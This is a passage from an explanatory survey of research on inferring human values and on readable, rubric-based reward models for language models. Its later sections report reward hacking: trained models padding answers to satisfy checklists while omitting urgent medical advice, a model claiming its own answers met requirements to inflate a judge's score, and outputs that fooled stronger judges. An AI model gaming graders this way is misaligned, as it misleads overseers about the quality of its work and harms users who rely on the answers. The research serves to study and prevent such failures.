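The largest practical obstacle is the number of questions. The published settings for the firefighter test imply about 88,000 pairs to compare for each simulated person, on top of the first batch. At ten seconds a pair, a real person would need more than 240 hours. The new method's questions are easier than the earlier method's because they ask people only about their own priorities, while the earlier method needs answers for weights that may not match anyone's priorities. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer questions.

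### Swiss train passengers

The same group had already tried a simpler version, without policies, on real people's choices in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025). They used a Swiss survey in which 388 travellers each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the values of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided the choices.

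Representativeness was 0.807 with a single set of weights for everybody and 0.845 with three groups. On average, 262 travellers fell into a group that cared almost only about comfort, 88 into one that put time first, and 38 into one that put cost first. The program had no information about why people were travelling, but the groups make sense. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group and 9 per cent of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16 per cent of the cost group and 8 per cent of the sample.

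This is better evidence than a simulation, but the gain from grouping is small, about a third of a choice out of nine per traveller. Adding groups nearly always improves the fit, and the paper reports no test on choices left out of the fitting.

The travellers also never said what comfort meant to them. The researchers decided that a route was more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28 per cent of the pairs, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, and the researchers did not constrain how the model scored comfort. They suspect that this is why the single set of weights put almost all the weight on comfort. If so, the model's comfort score partly reflects whatever else affected people's choices.

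The study also gives a rough idea of how much representativeness is lost by making a model readable. An ordinary reward model, with no values built in, reached a representativeness of 0.964. But when the researchers compared parts of its network with the three values, coherence was about 0.5 or lower, no better than chance. Some of the ordinary model's advantage may come from memorising the data. The rest suggests that people's choices are more complicated than a weighted sum of three simple values.

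Learning the meanings first and the weights afterwards did worse still, at 0.750. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain why with an example, retold here with three routes. A traveller ranks the routes 1, 3, 2 for speed and 2, 3, 1 for comfort, and prefers them overall in the order 1, 2, 3. Suppose the scores for speed and comfort are (1, 0) for route 1, (0, 1) for route 2 and (0.3, 0.3) for route 3. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which is the right order. A score of (0.3, 0.7) for route 3 fits the speed and comfort rankings equally well, but it lies on the straight line between the other two routes' scores. Route 3's total can then never be the lowest, so no weights reproduce the traveller's overall order. The program therefore has to use the overall choices to help decide what the values mean.

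### Different weights, same behaviour

Even with an accurate grounding, several sets of weights may fit the same choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* tested this with simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. From the driver's routes, the program inferred weights of 0.15 for sustainability, 0.41 for comfort and 0.45 for efficiency. These weights led to the same routes because roads that save time there also tend to save fuel.

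The mistake is harmless as long as faster roads also use less fuel. If the fastest road began to use the most fuel, a system with the inferred weights would give up time to save fuel, which this driver does not want. In the firefighter environment, where the two values conflict more often, the same method recovered the weights to within about 0.002.

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, studied a similar ambiguity between people's own values and the norms around them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of 1,000 units of money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Their simulated players, which they tuned to resemble people in earlier experiments, demand

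w × (what their own values suggest) + (1 − w) × (what others seem to accept)

Suppose one player follows only their own values and demands 600. Another prefers an equal split of 500 each, believes that others accept 700, and gives both equal weight, so this player also demands 600. If the other side rejects the demand, we can tell the two players apart because the first asks for 600 again, while the second asks for less.

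The researchers tried two ways of telling such players apart. In the first, an observer played extra rounds with the player and chose replies that the player had not faced before. In the second, the observer asked what the player would have done if earlier rounds had gone differently. Both methods increased confidence in the estimates, and the hypothetical questions needed fewer interactions. All the players were simulated, however, and real people may not know what they would have done.

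### Wants and mistakes

New situations and better questions cannot remove an ambiguity that arises because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns wants into behaviour with all its errors and biases. Together they produce the person's policy:

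p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π, and for any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Suppose a passenger always takes the slower, more expensive train. The passenger may want exactly that and plan perfectly, may want nothing and act from fixed habit, or may want to save time and money but always do the opposite of what would achieve it. Observing more of the passenger's choices cannot distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same choices.

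Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation contains the policy, since applying the planner p to the reward R gives the policy π. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy alone. Absurd explanations, such as "the person wants to do whatever they do", come close to this minimum because a program can build them from the policy with a few extra instructions. Simplicity also cannot separate a reward from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length.

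A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is longer, but they do not prove it.

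Their result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people plan, but every practical method makes some assumption about that. The formula for comparisons allows for random mistakes, but many human errors are systematic. If passengers regularly underestimate how unpleasant a long wait between trains will be, a program using the formula will assign too little weight to their comfort. The simulated people in the firefighter and car tests answered according to their weights, so those tests could not reveal this problem.

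Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues makes some of these assumptions. It names the values in advance, collects answers about each one separately, and requires positive weights. If people answer sincerely, this rules out the explanation that they want the opposite of safety or comfort. It still cannot distinguish someone who gives a value little weight from someone who makes a systematic mistake in the overall choice.

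Other researchers model people's mistakes explicitly. Owain Evans and colleagues, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, estimated people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. This can work well if the list of biases is right. A more flexible approach starts with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adjusts it to fit the data. It needs less prior knowledge, but relies on people being fairly rational.

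People's judgements of each other may also help. We often agree that someone has acted against their own interests, which suggests that we share assumptions a program could learn. But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

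## How does a readable set of criteria train a language model?

For the simulated firefighters and cars, researchers learned one reward per value and a set of weights to combine them. The same two-part structure works for language models. A reward model of this kind scores a reply on several named concepts and combines the scores in a weighted sum:

r = w · c

Here c is the list of concept scores and w is the list of weights, which may depend on the request. Suppose the praise for the café budget scores 0.2 for honesty and 0.9 for kindness, and the correction about the missing rent scores 0.9 and 0.5. For a user who wants the budget checked, weights of 2 and 1 give the praise a total of 1.3 and the correction 2.3. For a user who wants encouragement on opening day, weights of 0.5 and 2 give the praise 1.9 and the correction 1.45. If the result looks wrong, a developer can check whether the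 scores or the weights caused it.

### Ten concepts in a bottleneck

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues built a reward model of this type in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025). An existing language model, LLaMA-2 7B, turns the request and the reply into a long list of numbers. A small network called the encoder reduces that list to ten scores: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Another network uses only the request to produce a weight for each score. Engineers call this design a *concept bottleneck* because everything the reward model uses from a reply has to pass through the named scores.

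Training requires knowing which of two replies is better overall and on each concept. That makes eleven answers for every pair, so Laguna and colleagues looked for a way to ask fewer questions. The best method estimated how much each possible answer would reduce the model's uncertainty and put the most informative questions first. Over five runs, it improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than asking random questions did. Asking about the concepts with the most uncertain scores made little difference.

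The method of choosing questions affected how quickly the concept scores improved, but had little effect on how accurately the model predicted which reply was better overall. Overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concept scores are right, and a developer who checked only the overall predictions could miss an inaccurate honesty score.

GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the labels for honesty and the other concepts. It compared replies from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by 17 language models, and judged which did better on each concept. "Honesty" in this reward model therefore means roughly what GPT-4o considers the more honest of two replies. Laguna and colleagues tested only the reward model's predictions and did not use it to train a language model.

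An earlier model, ArmoRM (2024), has 19 named scores and also weights them according to the request. Laguna and colleagues object that it defines some concepts more than once, that its labels are spread unevenly across datasets, and that nobody had tested the named scores separately.

### Criteria written as sentences

Each score in a concept bottleneck needs labels for that concept. A *rubric* is a list of weighted, written criteria that avoids this need, because a language model acting as *judge* scores how well a reply meets each one. Adding a criterion takes a few sentences instead of thousands of labels. Rule-Based Rewards, a forerunner that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, used written criteria to shape a model's behaviour during training.

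In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning in medicine and science with a separate rubric for each question. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and coding because a program can check the answer. No program can check most medical advice, but a rubric can divide the judgement into parts, such as whether the answer names the warning signs and says when to seek urgent help. Throughout training, the language model writes new answers, a judge marks them against the question's rubric, and the marks become the model's reward.

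*OpenRubrics* (2025) points out that experts are too expensive to write the checklists in large numbers, and that developers who prompt a language model to write them have little control over the quality.

### Turning a constitution into 329 criteria

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude into a rubric. They then tested whether changing a readable weight in the rubric changes the trained model's behaviour as expected.

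Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, went through the constitution section by section and drafted the criteria. Each one quotes a passage, defines a behaviour, describes every level of a scoring scale and adds notes for the judge. For example, the constitution tells Claude to keep to its absolute limits even when it cannot answer an argument for crossing them. Under the matching criterion, a reply scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers or offers to yield "just this once", and 2 if it crosses a limit or comes close. The finished rubric has 329 criteria, about 60 per cent of them on avoiding harm and being helpful.

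Gaebler and colleagues set four requirements for the rubric:

- **Coverage.** The rubric should include every behaviour that matters, even those nobody plans to adjust. Without a criterion for accuracy, a higher weight on something else could make replies less accurate and no score would show it.
- **Coherence.** Each criterion should measure one behaviour. A single criterion for political balance cannot distinguish a reply that argues both sides from one that argues neither, so the researchers replaced it with one for liberal arguments and one for conservative arguments.
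- **Monotonicity.** A higher score should always mean more of the behaviour. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, and on a single scale the best point would lie in the middle, where no fixed weight can aim. Two criteria, one for each fault, solve the problem.
- **Judgeability.** The judge should be able to score the criterion from the information it has. The researchers dropped deliberate underperformance, because one reply does not show what the model could have done.

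They then had GPT-5.4-mini score the same replies repeatedly and rewrote criteria that got inconsistent marks.

### A comparison that detects flattery

Some behaviour cannot be identified from a single reply. If a user shares a poem they love and the assistant rates it 5 out of 5, the assistant may be flattering the user or may think the poem is excellent. The first draft of the sycophancy criterion was based on features such as praise, so it would also have penalised deserved praise.

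The revised test is counterfactual. The judge rewrites the request without the user's opinion, gets a fresh reply from the same model, and compares the substance of the two replies, ignoring tone and length. If the fresh reply rates the poem 3, the original rating of 5 moved towards what the user wanted to hear, so the original reply scores on sycophancy. An original rating of 1 would have moved the other way and would score on a separate criterion, "performative independence", which covers disagreeing for show. For the discrimination criterion, the judge similarly removes details such as names and pronouns and checks whether the assessment changes.

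The test depends partly on chance, because the model might have rated the poem 4 in another fresh reply. Gaebler and colleagues expect such errors to even out over many comparisons, though each score still contains them.

### Who scores and what training means

Many of the 329 criteria concern situations that never arose in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues used only 89. They kept the criteria whose scores varied enough to be informative and those they planned to adjust.

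The experiments used three models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each request, the researchers prepared a varied set of candidate replies. A harmful request, for instance, had two replies from an existing dataset, a milder rewrite and a refusal. The model they were about to train scored every candidate on the 89 criteria. The same model then received the full constitution and ranked the candidates by repeatedly picking the best one left.

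The weights are those that make these rankings most probable. The method assumes that the chance of picking a reply is proportional to e^r, where r is its weighted score. If three replies score 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking the highest-scoring one first is e² / (e² + e + 1), or about 0.67. The probability of then picking the second from the remaining two is e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 0.49. With only two replies, this is the reward-model formula from the café example.

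To train a model, the researchers changed one or more weights, selected the highest-scoring of a few prepared replies to each of a new set of requests, and fine-tuned the model to imitate the selected replies. This is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, in which a model can search for any reply that scores well, because changing a weight can only change which prepared reply is selected. The method therefore doesn't test whether readable criteria would still work under stronger optimisation.

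Because Gemma produces both the scores and the rankings used to weight them, a criterion it misunderstands can affect both, and the fit will not expose the error. The final tests rely less on Gemma's judgment. A different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged political lean, helpfulness and harm, while the researchers measured sycophancy and gender bias directly from the trained models' ratings and recommendations.

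### What changing the weights did

For political lean, the researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal arguments by the same amount, β. At β = 1, a reply that scores one point higher on conservative arguments and one point lower on liberal ones gains one standard deviation of the original reward. They tried values from −3 to 3, and an infinite value that gives political lean strict priority over the other criteria. The other criteria still matter even then, because the scores are whole numbers on short scales and ties are common.

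The training set had 1,000 questions on 18 families of political issues. The tests used 200 new questions on those issues and 200 on seven others, including abortion, guns and climate. As β rose, all three models moved towards conservative positions, including on the seven issues absent from training. On a scale from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative), Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range covered by a collection of existing models.

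To increase helpfulness, the researchers raised the weight on four criteria, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult, and did not change the weights on the criteria about harm. All three models became more helpful and more harmful. This was almost unavoidable, because the researchers had selected requests for which the more helpful reply was also the less safe one. The result is useful because a developer could choose a point along this trade-off without collecting new preferences.

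The two adjustments were mostly independent. Changing political lean barely affected harm. More weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially Gemma when it had a strong conservative setting. Scores on 200 general knowledge questions changed little across the settings. On an instruction-following test, Gemma generally did better than before training, and the other two did worse.

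The sycophancy experiment best shows why readable weights are useful. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward favoured flattering replies. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The same tendency would have been hidden in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see it and reverse it.

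Gaebler and colleagues measured the effect by asking each model to rate the same text out of 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. A larger penalty on sycophancy and performative independence greatly reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for arguments. At the strongest penalties, the gap was smaller than in any of the existing models used for comparison, but it did not disappear. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to imprecise scoring. A version that forbids positive weights on bad behaviour and negative weights on good behaviour gave similar results.

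### Labels with a gender bias

In the last experiment, a model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs. Women made up at least 90 per cent of the workers in one job and at most 10 per cent in the other. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns, so a model that ignored these details would match the stereotype half the time.

They then deliberately corrupted the rankings, reversing each counter-stereotypical preference with probability q, which ranged from 0 to 1. At q = 0, 52 to 58 per cent of the preferences matched the stereotype, depending on the model, and at q = 1 they all did. Five ordinary reward models learned the bias, and the language models trained with them recommended stereotypical films more often. With the rubric, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little.

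The rubric could not easily learn the bias because its discrimination criterion measures how much a person's treatment changes with their identity, but not who benefits, so no weight on that criterion can favour nursing jobs for women. Leaving this information out is an effective defence, but it would also prevent the rubric from learning a legitimate preference that no criterion expresses. The comparison also favours the rubric, because the corrupted preferences were a quarter of the 800 rankings used to fit its weights, whereas the ordinary reward models were further trained entirely on 400 pairs from the job task.

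These experiments used only one training run per setting, so the published error bands show variation between test questions, not between runs. The main effects are still unlikely to be flukes, because the trend was consistent across several settings and three models.

Gaebler and colleagues also compared the rubrics' rankings with those of well-known reward models. On the harmful requests, the rubrics for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the reward models about as well as the reward models agreed with each other. For GPT-OSS, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other tasks. Disagreement does not necessarily mean that a rubric is wrong, because reward models can be biased. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, describes an automated search which found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model of the kind used in this comparison, often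 wrongly favoured replies with redundant spacing or made-up content.

### Recovering principles from choices

The process can also run in the opposite direction, from preferences to written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce people's choices. A language model is given pairs of replies and the choice made for each pair, and proposes reasons for the choices, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the data. The software discards principles that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs or do not help, and ranks the rest by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly.

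Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons made by people. GPT-4o already matches most of these choices, so giving it a list of principles did not improve its predictions much. The researchers therefore reversed every choice. GPT-4o matched 34 per cent of the reversed choices without principles. When given principles learned from half the data, it matched 61 per cent of the other half.

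The method is perhaps more useful for finding bad reasons for preferring a reply. In two large collections of chatbot conversations, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" reply applied to nearly all choices and predicted about 57 per cent of them. In AlpacaEval, the principle of choosing a numbered list applied to only 12 per cent of pairs but was right for 73 per cent of those. A developer who trained on these data without checking would reward long answers and lists.

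The method does not show that people actually used these reasons, and Findeis and colleagues warn that several different lists may explain the same choices equally well. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) instead asks people, building a constitution from the reasons they give for particular choices and from their general values. Survey participants strongly preferred it to one made by Inverse Constitutional AI. That preference does not mean it predicts choices better, but it includes the reasons that a bare comparison omits.

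In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to reward models. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write rubrics, rewarding it when a judge using the rubric agreed with the reward model. They studied one reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and another trained on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model favoured concrete results ("even if minor inaccuracies"), a confident tone and acceptance of the user's premises. The rubric for the second penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. In a separate test on web pages, a reward model preferred an attractive page with broken buttons.

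In March 2026, Sodhi and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether editing a criterion would reliably change the model trained on it. Gaebler and colleagues have since shown that it can, for a few criteria and with gentle training.

### A list is not yet a rule

A list of principles without weights leaves open what to do when they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, kept the principles fixed and changed only how they were combined. In one version a language model read the whole list and decided, and in the other the option favoured by a majority of the principles won. The two versions agreed on only 73 per cent of comparisons, where chance agreement would be about half. The language model predicted people's choices slightly better, at 64.5 per cent against 60.7 per cent. Some of the language model's accuracy must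 come from priorities that are not in the list.

When Clifford and colleagues filtered out poor principles and rewrote vague ones, agreement rose to 78 per cent and the gap in accuracy shrank to about one point. This suggests that better principles reduce the need for hidden judgement. Their trials of decision trees also support using simple sums instead. A tree that reproduces a majority vote of 29 principles needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, end points, which makes it hard to read even though it asks one question at a time.

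Sodhi and colleagues' most accurate rubrics, by contrast, were easier to read as prose but showed less about how a score was reached. Their early rubrics had explicit caps, such as a maximum overall score for any reply with an invented citation, and later ones had percentage weights. The final, most accurate rubrics dropped most of these caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria.

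### Where readability ends

Even with explicit weights, a person can read only the last step of the calculation. A neural network computes each concept score, and a large language model acting as judge marks each criterion. Different judges may also interpret the same wording differently.

A score can carry information that its name does not suggest. In a concept bottleneck like that of Laguna and colleagues, training adjusts the encoder to fit both the concept labels and the overall choices. The labels show which reply is more readable, but not by how much. The encoder can therefore rank the replies correctly while using the size of the gap between their scores to encode something else that predicts choices, such as length. Specialists call this *leakage*. A weight that a developer takes to reward readability would then partly reward long replies.

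Laguna and colleagues found a related problem in the language models that feed the encoder. Models that had probably seen UltraFeedback during their own training already had strongly correlated concepts, and adding concept labels did not improve their performance. The researchers therefore used LLaMA-2, which was released before the dataset.

Correlated scores also make weights harder to interpret. A post on LessWrong, *do reward models encode what their labels claim*, examined ArmoRM's 19 scores on 800 pairs of replies. The scores for safety and honesty had a correlation of 0.86, so raising the weight on one would largely reward the other. On 200 pairs selected to differ mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness score picked the better reply 67 per cent of the time, less often than the scores for safety (71 per cent) and engagement (72 per cent). The post is a weak source because LessWrong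 automatically rejected it as written with AI assistance, but its code is public and its results fit the concern Laguna and colleagues raised about ArmoRM's untested scores.

Researchers can look inside the networks with the tools in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), but they can easily misread what they find. An ordinary reward model's final score is a weighted sum of its last layer's activity, which is a sum of contributions from all the earlier parts. The score therefore splits exactly into one number per part, much as r = w · c splits into one number per concept.

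Nadaf compared these numbers with an experiment that, for about 695 pairs of replies, replaced a part's activity on the better reply with its activity on the worse one and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between the two measures would be close to 1 if large contributions meant large effects, but it was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. One likely reason is that other parts compensate when one changes, which the exact sum does not capture.

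## Do readable criteria stand up to optimisation?

Gaebler and colleagues trained their models only on replies prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a rubric, because training keeps pushing the model towards any kind of answer that the rubric scores too highly.

### Scoring 8 out of 13

Suppose a parent tells an AI medical assistant that their baby has a fever. A rubric gives 5 points for saying clearly when to go to hospital, 3 for recommending fluids, 3 for explaining how to take a temperature, and 2 for a sympathetic tone. An answer that never mentions the hospital but meets the other three criteria scores 8/13, or 0.62. An answer that says only when to go to hospital scores 5/13, or 0.38. Training would favour the answer without the hospital advice, even though that criterion has the largest weight.

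A weight above 8 would reverse the order. But in general, a critical criterion needs more weight than all the others combined. In a rubric with 29 other criteria weighing 3 each, it would need more than 87, and the others would barely affect the score.

Training also improves the model on the easy criteria first. Suppose the model gives the hospital advice in 20 per cent of its answers and meets each easy criterion in half of them. Meeting the easy criteria every time would add 0.5 × 8/13, about 0.31, to its average score. Giving the hospital advice twice as often would add only 0.2 × 5/13, about 0.08, and requires medical judgement. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about weighted checklists in general, because they award fixed points for each criterion however hard it is to meet.

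Before training anything, the paper tested the argument by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Training had the effect these edits suggest. The paper trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model's score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, or "coverage", rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on "appropriateness", or whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians had agreed on the appropriateness criteria, and training never used them. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about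 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which is that the assistant should not bury the referral in a long text.

### A judge that accepts too much

A score can rise while answers get worse, either because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes.

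The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not affect training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92 per cent of both.

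Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

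By the end of the weak medical run, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of the credit behind the apparent progress. The rise in this share is better evidence of hacking than its level, because mistakes are bound to be more common among borderline criteria that have just gained credit, even though the weak judge wrongly accepted only about 10 per cent of all medical criteria before training. The share rose by the same amount, about 25 points, in versions of the model two and four times as large. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept almost all of its gain.

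The remaining 15–21 per cent under the strong judge is harder to interpret. On a separate set of answers, the strong judge matched medical experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been correct. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

They sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly credited criteria into three kinds:

- **Part of a requirement (36 per cent).** The criterion asks for two things, and the judge accepts one.
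- **Something implied (35 per cent).** The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes, or overlooks a missing reason.
- **Something similar (29 per cent).** The judge accepts a related idea, or any statement on the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge of the same type would therefore probably make fewer mistakes without eliminating any of the three kinds.

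*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges more directly. It took 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. In one example, the criterion requires the assistant to ask where a patient lives, because the schedule for checkups after heart surgery varies by region. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ, but the judge gives it full credit.

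Models can also learn to raise their scores by praising their own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one training run produced a model that said its answers were correct or met the requirements. A keyword search flagged 75.2 per cent of its answers for such claims. When the same judge regraded them with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

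A more sophisticated judge does not always solve the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model using judges that reason before scoring. The model's outputs also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used to measure real quality.

### A rubric that leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues next looked at the medical model trained with the strong judge. With the rubric in hand, the three panel models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

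| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, which is what the rubrics mostly rewarded. About 90 per cent of their weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, disclaimer or formatting style. Less than 9 per cent was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. This is a correlation, and the study did not test whether a more balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

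Part of the preference for the untrained model may come from the judges' instructions, under which a response listing many items with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is reasonable, but it counts against the kind of answer that training had produced. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with two other judges and found that the result depends on the subject. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66 per cent of pairs and the other in 94 per cent. In science, the figures were 1 and 90 per cent. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model.

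Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, collected 12,147 cases from medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks in which the answer that scored higher on a rubric written by a language model lost a comparison made without the rubric. In a third of them, the higher-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. Loose wording, such as "mentions in some way", accounted for 29 per cent, faulty reference answers for 14 per cent, and missing requirements for good content for at most 1 per cent. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the cases, but they suggest that rubric writers should add penalties before requirements.

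### What the two causes mean for a model of values

When a judge makes a mistake, the written model of values may still be sound, because a judge can misapply a correct criterion. Developers can then use a better judge, split criteria that contain several requirements, or replace the judge with a calculation where something can be counted, as in Osman and d'Inverno's properties.

An omission is a fault in the model of values itself, so even a perfect judge could not correct it by applying the incomplete list more exactly. Checkable properties have the same weakness, since an idea with no matching property adds nothing to Osman and d'Inverno's score. The problem is especially serious for values about what an answer must not do. Honesty requires an answer not to mislead, and nobody can list every way of misleading someone. In one case from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the available evidence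 could not settle the question, but an answer that gave a definite probability of 0.0 per cent scored 64 points more than an honest one.

### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rubric a less predictable target. Their training method compares several answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average. At each step, they leave out a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria and score every answer in the group on the same remaining ones.

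They compared the training judge with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in training. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores for an 8-billion-parameter model late in training:

| Training reward | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 30 per cent left out | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 50 per cent left out | 30.1 | 57.4 |

The gain from dropout, which leaves out some of the rubric's criteria during training, comes mostly from a slower decline in score after the peak. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout. In medicine, leaving out 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than using them all.

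Dropout is only a partial remedy, in part because it does not change which answer scores higher on average. If each criterion in the fever example has an even chance of counting, the wrong answer, which omits hospital advice, still averages 4 points, against 2.5 for the answer with only hospital advice. Yang and colleagues show that dropout only rescales an answer's average advantage, and adds the most noise when that advantage depends on a single criterion. They suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts, but do not claim to have established this. Dropout also does not add criteria missing from the original list.

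Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tested the method independently and found gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks. In chatbot training, they also found that the total rubric score kept rising while the score on conciseness criteria fell, because other qualities had more criteria and more weight. Their remedy sorts the criteria into broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style, scores each answer against the rest of its group on each quality, and weights the qualities equally. On a chat benchmark this scored 72.5, against 69.5 for the better dropout setting and 67.4 for the ordinary rubric. Averaging the raw scores for each quality scored 64.8, because qualities with widely spread scores dominated the average.

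### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a different way to combine the criteria. Its method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points if it applies.

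If the fever rubric puts the hospital advice, the fluids and the temperature instructions in one group, that group is worth 11 points. An answer without the hospital advice can then earn only the 2 points for tone. But an answer with only the hospital advice scores 0, so the reward gives the model less guidance on how to improve a poor answer. In the paper, when all the criteria were in a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers compared in training, so the model could learn nothing from those sets.

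The paper compared several rewards on Qwen3-4B, with three training runs for each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
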